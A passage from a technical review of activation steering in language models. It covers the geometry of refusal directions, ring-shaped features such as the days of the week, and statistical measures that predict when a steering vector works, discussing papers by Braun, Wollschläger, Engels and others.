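But differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. At less than a third of that strength, all 11 directions still made the model refuse at least 91 percent of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless ones ranged from 38 to 82 percent. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are distinguishable at moderate strengths. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect even at the strength they chose for their main results, and refusal rates stayed near their starting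 level of 50 percent.

The directions also changed how the model refused. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person always led mainly to refusals citing the model's own limitations. The direction for incomplete requests usually led to replies that the request was unclear. Elsewhere, the refusals matched the directions less closely. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

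To explain the similar effects, Joad and colleagues looked for a shared core of sparse autoencoder features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose activity increased most on refused requests. They report that 893 features at layer 20 were on all 11 lists. That figure must be wrong, because their table of overlaps shows two lists with only 767 features in common, so at most 767 can be on all 11.

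Even a core of several hundred features would be far more than chance, since two random lists would share about 61. But some of the overlap could come from ties. If fewer than 1,000 features became more active on refused requests, tied features would have filled the rest of each list, possibly the same ones every time.

The cosines are simpler evidence of a shared core. If each category's direction were a common vector plus an unrelated part of its own, an average cosine of 0.55 would mean that the common vector accounted for 55 percent of each direction's squared length. The actual cosines are less uniform, because categories share more within their own group than with the other group.

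### Cones of up to five dimensions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from the effect on refusal instead of from average activations. They used gradient descent to search for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. These combinations form a cone:

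$$\mathcal R_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The weights can't be negative because reversing a direction would reverse its effect. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, but this decline was slower in larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that wider activations leave room for more directions. The smallest Qwen model they tested has activations of 1,536 numbers, and the largest has 5,120.

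A cone like this could pass a test of concentration. Unit vectors drawn at random from a five-dimensional cone would have an average pairwise cosine of 0.70 and an $\bar R$ of 0.84, even though the cone's edges are at right angles to one another.

The cone also doesn't require five separate mechanisms. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depended on only one direction and rose in proportion to how far the activation moved along it. Five perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine of about 0.45 with that direction, and a push along any of them, or along any non-negative combination of them, would make refusal more likely. This resembles SteerCheck's result, where directions nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector may have steered about as well as the vector itself.

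Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter test, which counts two directions as representationally independent if intervening on one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. Perpendicular directions often failed this test because later layers mix them. When the researchers searched for directions that passed, they found several that affected refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several together had a larger effect than intervening on one. These results are better evidence of multiple mechanisms than the cones are. However, the researchers optimized all the directions toward the same example responses, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

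### Where one refusal direction is enough

Some refusals come close to sharing a direction. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, the highest in the study by Joad and colleagues. A vector halfway between them would be only 12 degrees from each. The two directions are not identical, since directions from repeated samples of the same category had a cosine of 0.99, but treating them as one would introduce little error. Both directions came from the SorryBench benchmark, but the agreement does not depend on that dataset alone, since the CoCoNot safety direction had cosines of 0.88 and 0.89 with them.

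The pair of categories closest to the earlier example of weapons and medical advice is help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Their directions had a cosine of 0.80, or an angle of 37 degrees, so they are quite similar.

Joad and colleagues also computed a general refusal direction from 11,872 refused harmful requests and 8,048 answered harmless ones. They compared it with directions from 100 small samples, each containing 32 refused and 32 answered requests. The cosine similarity averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.90. This doesn't show that the direction is concentrated around "a single mode", as they conclude, because the average of several distinct clusters would be just as stable.

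The experiment provides an estimate of the noise. For a sample of 32 to reach a cosine of 0.96 with the general direction, the difference between one refused and one answered request must have a cosine of about 0.52 with it. Individual differences would therefore be about as scattered as in the worked example with $\bar R = 0.5$.

### Days of the week

Several directions for refusal might just be several one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that cannot be split up this way. They call a multi-dimensional feature $f$ reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions:

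- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- **Mixture:** the feature combines two distributions that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. An example would be dog breeds, if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes:

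$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information $I$ between two parts of a feature over all rotations, where $I$ measures how much knowing one part tells us about the other. An $S$ near 0 means that the feature could be two independent ones. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band, whose width depends on $\epsilon$ (0.1 in the paper's tests). A high $M_\epsilon$ suggests that much of the data lies in fewer dimensions. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

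In the toy example with answer letters, $S$ is 0. The behavior contributes the same amount to every difference vector, whatever the letter, so the two parts are independent. The example needs two directions, but each is an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

Neither $S$ nor the mixture index can show that a ring is continuous. Points spread evenly around a circle would have a high $S$, and no band could contain more than about 22 percent of them. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon would also have a high $S$, and their mixture index would be 29 percent because no band covers more than two clusters.

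Engels and colleagues applied the indices to GPT-2, a small 2019 model from OpenAI. They grouped similar sparse autoencoder features into 1,000 clusters and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. Three clusters that they had already picked out by eye showed days, months and years in order around circles. When they ranked the clusters by $S(1-M_\epsilon)$, the day, month and year clusters came 9th, 28th and 15th. They could not tell whether the other high-scoring clusters were real multi-dimensional features that they had failed to interpret.

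No single steering vector can move every point on a ring to the next one. Suppose the days of the week lie on a regular heptagon, and we build contrast pairs for "one day later" by subtracting Monday's activation from Tuesday's, Tuesday's from Wednesday's, and so on around the week. The seven difference vectors point in evenly spaced directions and add up to zero, so $\bar R$ would be 0 apart from noise, even though the model represents the order of the days perfectly.

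### Tests of whether models use the ring

A circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 had circles for both days and months, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the day problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143.

In these two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested whether changing the position on the circle changed the answer. They trained a probe to find the circle within the five leading principal components, moved the activation to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this shifted the answer toward the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried positions off the circle, and the answer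 depended mainly on the angle. So the plane carries the information the model uses for this task, and neither axis is enough alone.

They still regard the ring as linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane within activation space. It would also count as linear under the definition in Lee and colleagues' survey.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another along two paths: a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days, and a straight line, as in ordinary steering. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes shifted to unrelated words. If the days were the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line between two days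 three apart would pass close to the center, where no day's activation lies.

Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities and compared distances between days on the two curves:

| Concept | Correlation with distance along the activation curve | Correlation with straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
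| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of the higher correlation is expected because both curves pass through the concepts in their natural order, so distance along either one mostly depends on how many steps separate two concepts. The steering experiment is stronger evidence that the order matters.

### A ring or seven separate states?

The curve between Monday and Tuesday might represent something, such as Monday evening, or it might just join two points. Engels and colleagues found some support for the first possibility. In Mistral, putting "very early on" before a day moved the activation toward the previous day, and putting "very late on" before it moved the activation toward the next.

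Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, retested this idea and concluded that the days are seven separate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, they combined each day with 22 clock times. Adding a time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

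Time of day had a mostly separate direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the ring. Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation partway around the ring had almost no effect on the prediction. Pushing the activation by the same amount along the part of the late-minus-early difference outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

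Moving around the ring at an early layer also changed the output in steps. Small moves had little effect near each day and much more between days. The change was smoother when Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28, near the output. That could explain why Wurgaft and colleagues, who also steered at layer 28, got results that looked continuous. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

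The days therefore still need a plane, but the points between them probably don't represent anything. A mixture model with seven components would be a fair description of the days.

### How context moves a word

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied a less specific kind of change in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. For about 1,000 words, they recorded the activation at the word in a neutral prompt and in five others, such as one about the word's sensory properties. They then subtracted the neutral activation from each of the other five, which gave a displacement for each word and prompt. These displacements are difference vectors for the prompt's wording instead of a behavior.

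They scaled the displacements to unit length and computed two statistics at three depths in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They concluded that no single vector could describe how context shifts the representations of words.

The first statistic is the leading variance share, which is the largest eigenvalue of the displacements' covariance matrix divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. The leading direction held between 7.3 and 14.6 percent of the variance. But computing the covariance subtracts the mean displacement, which removes any direction the displacements share, so the statistic measures only how they vary around that mean.

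If every displacement were the same vector plus evenly spread noise, one direction would describe the data as well as possible, yet with 1,000 words in 4,096 dimensions the leading share would be only about 0.002. A low share is therefore not evidence against a single direction. The measured shares are at least 30 times higher, which shows that the scatter is uneven. One outlier coordinate with a tenth of the scatter would alone produce a share of about 0.10.

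The second statistic, the spherical variance, does address agreement. It is the average squared angle between the displacements and their central direction $\mu^*$:

$$V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \arccos(u_i\cdot\mu^*)^2$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the direction that minimizes this average. $V$ ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, which corresponds to typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees. If the displacements were evenly spread, $V$ would be about 2.47.

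These values imply strong agreement. The cosine is a convex function of the squared angle over this range, so the average cosine must be at least $\cos\sqrt V$. $\bar R$ is therefore at least 0.79 in the tightest case and 0.65 in the loosest, both higher than the 0.5 in the worked example. If Hu and colleagues had not subtracted the mean, the leading direction would have held at least 63 percent of the squared length in the tightest case and 42 percent in the loosest.

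A single shared vector plus evenly spread noise would produce the same range of spherical variance if the noise's squared length were 0.6 to 1.4 times the vector's. So neither statistic supports rejecting a single vector, although both are compatible with the weaker claim that one vector leaves out a lot.

Other results in the study are better evidence that the remainder has structure. Displacements of more concrete words tended to lie closer to the central direction, with rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and angle. Hu and colleagues also used similarities between words' displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict the displacements of other words in three different models. Even after they subtracted the mean, the predictions partly aligned with the actual displacements, while predictions from shuffled similarities did not. Noise specific to one model could not produce this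 result.

A strong shared direction plus a systematic part that depends on the word probably describes these data best. The shared direction may come largely from the prompts' wording, since each prompt used the same words around every concept.

### Four kinds of plurality

| Kind | Example | Pattern | What a single vector would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtypes | Refusals of harmful and of unanswerable requests | Each subtype has a stable direction of its own | Compromise between the subtypes |
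| Shared core with variants | Context displacements, and refusals of different harmful requests | Every direction leans toward a common mean, with systematic differences around it | Capture the core and miss the variants |
| Ring, continuous or in separate states | Days of the week | Averages lie in order around a plane | Fail for "one day later", because the steps cancel |
| Noise | The earlier example with one true direction and $\bar R = 0.30$ | Individual vectors disagree, but their averages converge | Point close to the true direction |

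Comparing group averages distinguishes noise from the other kinds. In the noise example, the averages of two groups of 32 difference vectors would have a cosine of about 0.76, and those of two groups of 250 would reach 0.96, regardless of how a researcher chose the groups. The cosine between the averages of two different subtypes would level off below 1 as the groups grew. Shuffling the category labels provides a null distribution for this comparison.

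Subtypes are harder to distinguish from a shared core, and a behavior can have both. If the variants around a core were unrelated, the cosines between the categories' directions would all be roughly equal. The refusal directions instead form two blocks, but the average cosine between the blocks is still 0.42, so they also share a common component.

A ring could also produce low agreement, and comparing the averages of two large groups might miss it. If each group contained transitions from every day of the week, both averages would be close to zero and their cosine would be mostly noise. To find the ring, the researcher would have to average the vectors for each starting day separately and then plot the seven averages.

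## Do these tests predict whether steering works?

Steering tends to work better for behaviors whose difference vectors point in more similar directions. The main studies that compare geometry with steering used average cosines and related measures, not uniformity tests or mixture models. Even when a behavior's vectors point in similar directions, steering pushes the model the wrong way on some questions, and the geometry hardly helps predict which ones.

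### Agreement and steering in 36 datasets

Braun and colleagues computed a steering vector for each of 36 multiple-choice datasets, using 250 contrast pairs per dataset, and tested it in Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 other questions. They measured the model's preference between the two answers with logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

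The effect of steering on a question is the change in $m$. The average effect was positive, but steering lowered $m$ on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way on datasets whose difference vectors had higher cosine similarity with the steering vector. In a thesis on the same datasets, Braun reports statistically significant rank correlations between the average cosine similarity and both outcomes.

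The correlation with wrong-way questions is stronger evidence than the correlation with effect size, which is partly automatic because poor agreement makes the steering vector shorter. For small pushes, the vector's length affects how far $m$ moves but not whether it rises or falls, so length alone can't explain why some datasets have fewer wrong-way questions.

Braun's length measurements also give a rough estimate of $\bar R$ for real behaviors. In the most steerable datasets, the difference vectors were on average about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an $\bar R$ of around 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were on average more than four times as long, which implies an $\bar R$ below about 0.25.

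A uniformity test would not separate these two groups. With 500 pairs and an $\bar R$ of 0.2, the standardized Rayleigh statistic would be about 860, compared with a cutoff of 1.645. A behavior can therefore pass the test by a wide margin even if steering moves nearly half of the questions the wrong way.

### Seven prompt formats, seven directions

Braun and colleagues also built the contrast pairs in seven formats, using different combinations of an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behavior had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, depending on which two formats they came from. Vectors from repeated samples of 200 or more pairs in one format had cosines above 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between formats.

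Yet all seven formats raised $m$ on average, and none was consistently the best. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one format were also largely easy to steer with the others. For many pairs of formats, the correlation across datasets was above 0.8.

A behavior can respond to steering without having a unique steering direction. The different vectors that steer it might still share one component that produces the entire effect. If each vector had a cosine of 0.26 with that component and they had nothing else in common, their cosine with each other would be about 0.07.

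The results for individual questions count against this explanation. If one shared component produced the whole steering effect, the same questions should respond to every vector. In Braun's thesis, the correlations between formats were much more mixed across questions than across datasets, and the vector from the five-example format had negative correlations with many of the others. Braun interprets the formats as giving different linear approximations of one nonlinear representation. Several separate directions that all influence the answer would fit the results equally well.

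Changing the format can also raise agreement without improving steering. When an instruction replaced the filled-in answer, the vectors did not steer better, even though vectors from only ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviors. Those cosines imply an $\bar R$ of roughly 0.7 or more, well above the 0.5 of the best behaviors in the original format.

The extra agreement may come from the instruction text, because it is the same in every pair for a behavior. Braun also notes that the test may have favored the original format, because the test questions contained no instructions or examples. Comparing $\bar R$ between behaviors makes sense only if their pairs have the same format.

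### The answer token as a shared cause

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering often shifts a model's output on individual examples in the opposite direction from the one intended. It attributes part of this to "steerability bias", meaning that some models are easier to steer toward answers in a particular position or with a particular token, whatever the behavior.

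The answer token could cause both low agreement and unreliable steering. Suppose the difference vectors for a behavior consist mostly of the contrast between "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" is the matching answer in 55 percent of the pairs. These vectors would point in two nearly opposite directions, so agreement would be low, but their average would lean toward "Yes". Steering with that average would help on the questions where "Yes" matches the behavior and hurt on the other 45 percent, even if the behavior had a clear direction of its own.

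There is a hint that this happened in the thesis by Braun, who computed steering vectors from small random subsets of the pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. For one of the least steerable datasets, the cosine averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so some subsets must have given vectors pointing roughly the opposite way. Evenly spread noise would have given nearly the same cosine every time. A strong component that changes sign from pair to pair would produce this much variation, and the answer token is the obvious candidate for that component.

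For the same dataset, the format with an instruction and no filled-in answer gave an average cosine of 0.99 (standard deviation 0.01). The low agreement in the original format is therefore only weak evidence that the behavior lacks a direction. Applying the earlier check for answer letters to "Yes" and "No" could test whether the answer token causes the low agreement.

### Six models and 38 datasets

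The results of Braun and colleagues come from one layer of one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 26 datasets about personas, five about truthfulness and seven about safety. They used half of each dataset to compute the steering vector and the geometric measures, and the other half to measure steerability, which they defined as the slope of the average $m$ against the multiplier $\lambda$.

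They compared four measures:

- **Mean alignment** is the average cosine with the steering vector, so it is nearly the same as $\bar R$.
- **The signal-to-noise ratio**, described earlier, compares the squared length of the steering vector with the variance of the activations.
- **Manifold capacity** is higher when fewer random dimensions are enough to separate the positive from the negative activations.
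- **Intrinsic dimension** estimates how many dimensions the difference vectors occupy locally, from the distances between each one and its two nearest neighbors.

The table shows their Pearson correlations with steerability:

| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
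| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Controlling for dataset removes each dataset's average, so what remains is mostly a comparison between layers. Controlling for layer leaves mostly a comparison between datasets, which is more relevant to someone deciding which behaviors to steer. A correlation of 0.68 is useful but leaves many exceptions. If mean alignment and steerability were both normally distributed, then of two behaviors, the one with the higher mean alignment would be more steerable about three times out of four.

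Intrinsic dimension was a poor predictor. Its correlation was negative for the persona datasets and positive for the other two groups. This is not very surprising, because noise can occupy many dimensions and still average out, as in the earlier example with one noisy direction.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these correlations. First, each combination of dataset and layer counts as one observation, but neighboring layers of a model are far from independent, so the data contain much less information than the same number of independent observations would. Second, Bhattarai and Alhanai did not scale the steering vectors to a common length, so a longer vector automatically gives a bigger push per unit of $\lambda$ and tends to have a steeper slope.

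They partly addressed the second problem by testing the squared length of the steering vector as a predictor by itself on the persona datasets. The full signal-to-noise ratio was generally the better predictor, except on Qwen3 4B. So length probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, but it may explain some of it. Comparing vectors at strengths that disturb the model equally, as SteerCheck did, would remove most of this effect.

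### A synthetic test with a known direction

To find out why these measures predict steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction $v_0$:

$$x = \alpha v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i v_i$$

The positive and negative activations differed only in the distribution of $\alpha$. The other directions $v_i$ acted as noise, with 20 to 120 active at a time. Each of the 6,000 runs drew 400 contrast pairs, computed the steering vector and measured its cosine with $v_0$.

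The rank correlation with that cosine was 0.90 for mean alignment and 0.91 for the signal-to-noise ratio. Both measures were only weakly related to the number of active noise directions (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that the measures probably work because they track how well the steering vector recovers the true direction.

But the experiment assumes there is exactly one direction to recover. With one direction and independent noise, more noise lowers both the mean alignment and the cosine with $v_0$, so a strong correlation between them is almost guaranteed. The experiment can't show what happens when a behavior has several directions. In the earlier example with ten unrelated sub-behaviors, $\bar R$ was similar, but the steering vector was far from every real direction.

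### The discriminability index

Braun and colleagues also tested a measure that does not depend on how the activations are paired. They place every activation on the line through the average positive and the average negative activation. If $\bar a$ is the midpoint between these averages and $s$ is the steering vector, the position of activation $a$ is

$$t(a) = \frac{2\,(a - \bar a)\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

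The negative activations then average −1 and the positive ones +1. The discriminability index $d'$ is the distance between these averages, in units of the typical spread around them:

$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\text{var}(t^+) + \text{var}(t^-)\big)}}$$

If the positive and negative activations are normally distributed along the line with equal variance, a random positive activation lies farther along it than a random negative one 76 percent of the time when $d' = 1$ and 98 percent when $d' = 3$.

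A behavior can have perfect agreement ($\bar R$) and a very low $d'$. In the earlier example where the members of every pair differed by 1 unit but the questions varied with a standard deviation of 10, $\bar R$ was 1 and $d'$ would be 0.1. In the 36 datasets, however, $d'$ and agreement were correlated, and higher values of each predicted larger steering effects and fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way.

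Braun then looked for better separation along the directions that two linear classifiers had learned. Even for behaviors that steered poorly, the positive and negative activations overlapped little or not at all. But Braun used the same 1,000 activations to train the classifiers and to measure the overlap, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show that the model represents those behaviors clearly along some other direction.

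The same problem affects $d'$, though less severely. If the labels were random and the two activations in each pair were independent, $d'$ on the training data would be about $\sqrt{2p_{\text{eff}}/n}$, where $p_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 300 pairs and an effective dimension of 940, that is 2.5. The two activations in a real pair share a question, which lowers this value, but a $d'$ of around 2 on training data may still be very weak evidence of a real separation.

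### Using d′ to choose a layer

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used $d'$ to avoid testing every layer. They studied five behaviors, including myopia and sycophancy, in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five steering strengths took 110 steered runs per behavior. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ took 5 runs, and trying the top three layers and keeping the best took 15.

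The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that these shortcuts achieved. For free-text answers, Hundia and colleagues tried three ways of recording the activations.

| Test | Where they recorded activations | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | Average over the whole response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | End of the prompt, before the response | 80% | 99% |
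| Free text | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The top three layers usually did nearly as well as the full search. A comparison with three randomly chosen layers would help, because any choice looks good for a behavior that steers well at most layers.

$d'$ was less useful for comparing behaviors. Hallucination had well-separated activations in all three models, with a maximum $d'$ of at least about 5, while survival instinct had a maximum of about 2.5 or less. But in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ raised the share of matching answers from 36 to 48 percent for hallucination and from 46 to 78 percent for survival instinct.

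Hundia and colleagues also ran each finished answer back through the model without steering and recorded which side of the midpoint its activation fell on. In the multiple-choice test, this almost perfectly identified which answers showed the behavior for myopia, corrigibility and hallucination (correlations of 0.92 to 1.00), but not for survival instinct and sycophancy (−0.07 to 0.30). The results in free text were inconsistent. Because the method needs an answer the model has already given, it can't predict beforehand which questions will respond to steering.

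### Fifty behaviors where separation predicted nothing

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie, and had another language model score the free-text answers. The separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with the average score under steering.

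With 50 behaviors, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24. Chance alone therefore can't explain why it is so much lower than the correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found. But Bas and Novak measured a different property, and the size of a separation can vary independently of the agreement among difference vectors.

Suppose the difference vectors for one behavior all have length 1 and point the same way, while those for another have length 10 and an $\bar R$ of 0.2. The second behavior's steering vector is about twice as long as the first's, even though its difference vectors agree far less in direction. $d'$ and the signal-to-noise ratio account for size, but only relative to the variation among activations.

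A steering vector's length can even be misleading when there are few pairs. In the earlier example with one noisy direction, a steering vector from ten pairs would have a length of about 1.42 and a cosine of 0.70 with the true direction. With 250 pairs, the length would fall to 1.02 and the cosine would rise to 0.98. Similarly, Bas and Novak found that as they added examples, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, but steering improved.

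The paper isn't entirely clear about which measure of separation was correlated with steering success. It first describes separation as a difference between activations, but later as a difference in "trait expression" between the positive and negative examples. If the correlation used the second definition, the result isn't about the geometry of the activations.

Braun and colleagues measured success by how much steering changed the model's preference, while Bas and Novak used the score that the steered answers reached. On Bas and Novak's measure, a trait that the model already shows without steering could score highly even if the vector did nothing.

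The type of behavior mattered much more than the separation. Steering gave average scores of 91 out of 100 for personality traits and 51 for public figures. Telling the same model to play the role gave 88 and 89. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. If so, steering may work poorly for some behaviors for reasons that the agreement among difference vectors would not reveal.

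### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

None of these measures explains why the same vector works on some questions and fails on others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation that still treats concepts as directions. It drops only the assumption that independent concepts lie at right angles, which can't hold once a model has more concepts than dimensions.

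In this account, the difference between any two activations is a weighted sum of concept directions. Each input has its own axis, which runs from its original activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector computed from many inputs rarely lies exactly along this axis, so it has one part along the axis, which moves the output toward the concept, and another at right angles to it.

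Gao, Zhang and colleagues summarize the perpendicular part with a plane. One of the plane's dimensions reflects the target concept, and the other reflects the main influence of the remaining concepts. The perpendicular part can bring out the target concept sooner or hold it back, depending on where it points within the plane. They call the favorable regions "sensitive sectors". Since the axis and the sectors differ between inputs, the same vector can work on one input and fail on another.

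The part of the steering vector perpendicular to an input's axis can be large even for behaviors that steer well. When $\bar R$ is 0.5, the typical difference vector is 60 degrees from the steering vector. If the input's axis lies along that difference vector, 75 percent of the steering vector's squared length is perpendicular to the axis.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues argue that a researcher can calculate the size of the perpendicular part but can't tell which sectors are sensitive. Which sectors help would depend on the combination of concepts behind the difference vector, but when there are more concepts than dimensions, different combinations can produce the same vector. For example, three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so adding the same amount of all three concepts leaves the difference vector unchanged.

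They tested the idea on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at greater strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. They also compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. If inputs with similar difference vectors responded similarly to steering, the concept should have appeared at similar strengths in both. The correlation between vector similarity and the gap in strength was only −0.034 and not statistically significant.

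This negative result is useful, but it doesn't show that the cylinder is the reason for the null correlation. The null correlation could also come from noisy difference vectors, since each was based on a single pair of prompts, or from errors in judging when the concept first appeared.

The maps of sensitive sectors are not very specific evidence of overlapping concepts either. Gao, Zhang and colleagues varied the perpendicular part around individual inputs and found stable regions where the model moved toward the target output and others where it moved away. But if the model's response is smooth, small pushes along the gradient will move it toward the target and small pushes against the gradient will move it away, so a single gradient could produce stable sectors without many overlapping concepts.

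Still, unreliable steering doesn't refute the idea that concepts are directions. Under the hypothesis, steering could fail on individual inputs even if every concept had one fixed direction, because the model's response would also depend on the other concepts present.

### Why a geometric pass still needs an intervention test

Braun acknowledges that the correlations don't prove that agreement makes steering work. A coherent linear representation of the behavior could produce both the agreement and the successful steering.

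In multiple-choice tests, the answer format could also produce both, because the contrast pairs and the test questions use the same answer tokens. The study by Gao, Peng and colleagues that reassigned the answer letters shows that this can be a serious problem.

Free-text tests remove the shared answer tokens, but there is less evidence from them. Hundia and colleagues' layer choices mostly carried over to free text, but their check on individual answers did not.

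Even without such artifacts, difference vectors can't show how the later layers will respond to an added vector. For example, steering had only a weak effect on hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, despite its high $d'$. So after a behavior passes the geometric tests, the researcher still has to add the vector and measure what the model does. The measurements should cover new questions, reassigned answer letters and free text, with comparison vectors like those in SteerCheck.

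The researcher should also report the number of questions on which $m$ moved the wrong way, as Braun and colleagues did. An average rise of 1 could mean that $m$ rose by 1 on every question, or that it rose by 2 on two thirds of them and fell by 1 on the rest.

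## What should be done when a behavior fails the tests?

The right response depends on why the behavior failed. Averaging more difference vectors helps if they are noisy, but if they follow two separate directions, it only gives a more precise estimate of a vector that matches neither.

| What the researcher finds | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low $\bar R$, but averages of different groups of pairs converge | Noise | More pairs |
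| A few prompts give directions unlike the rest | Inconsistent data | Drop those prompts, if a small trial supports it |
| Low agreement at one layer and high agreement at another | Wrong layer | Steer at the better layer |
| Subtypes have stable averages that point different ways | Several directions | A separate vector for each cluster |
| Averages lie in order along a curve | Curved structure | Steer along the curve |
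| No average is stable at any layer | No usable direction in these data | Prompting or further training |

### More pairs reduce noise, not disagreement

When difference vectors scatter evenly around one direction, the number of pairs needed to estimate it to within an angle $\theta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2\tan^2\theta}$$

where $\rho$ is again the long-run value of $\bar R$. To get within 10 degrees, a researcher would need about 100 pairs when $\rho = 0.5$, 330 when it is 0.3, and 3,200 when it is 0.1. A set of 250 pairs is therefore more than enough when agreement is moderate, but weak agreement may require thousands. More pairs can't resolve a disagreement between separate clusters.

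### When a single direction is cheap to find

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that rank-one steering, which uses a single vector, often fails because researchers have not found the right layer and strength. They studied 20 concepts, such as humor and hedging, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors. Another language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100.

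In one study, researchers computed the average pairwise cosine $\bar c$ at every layer, using activations at the end of the prompt, and then searched only the 15 layers where it was highest. The number of trials needed to reach 95 percent of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2 on average, and the best score hardly changed. Restricting the search noticeably lowered the score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. A behavior that fails at one layer should therefore be tested at others before anyone concludes that it lacks a direction.

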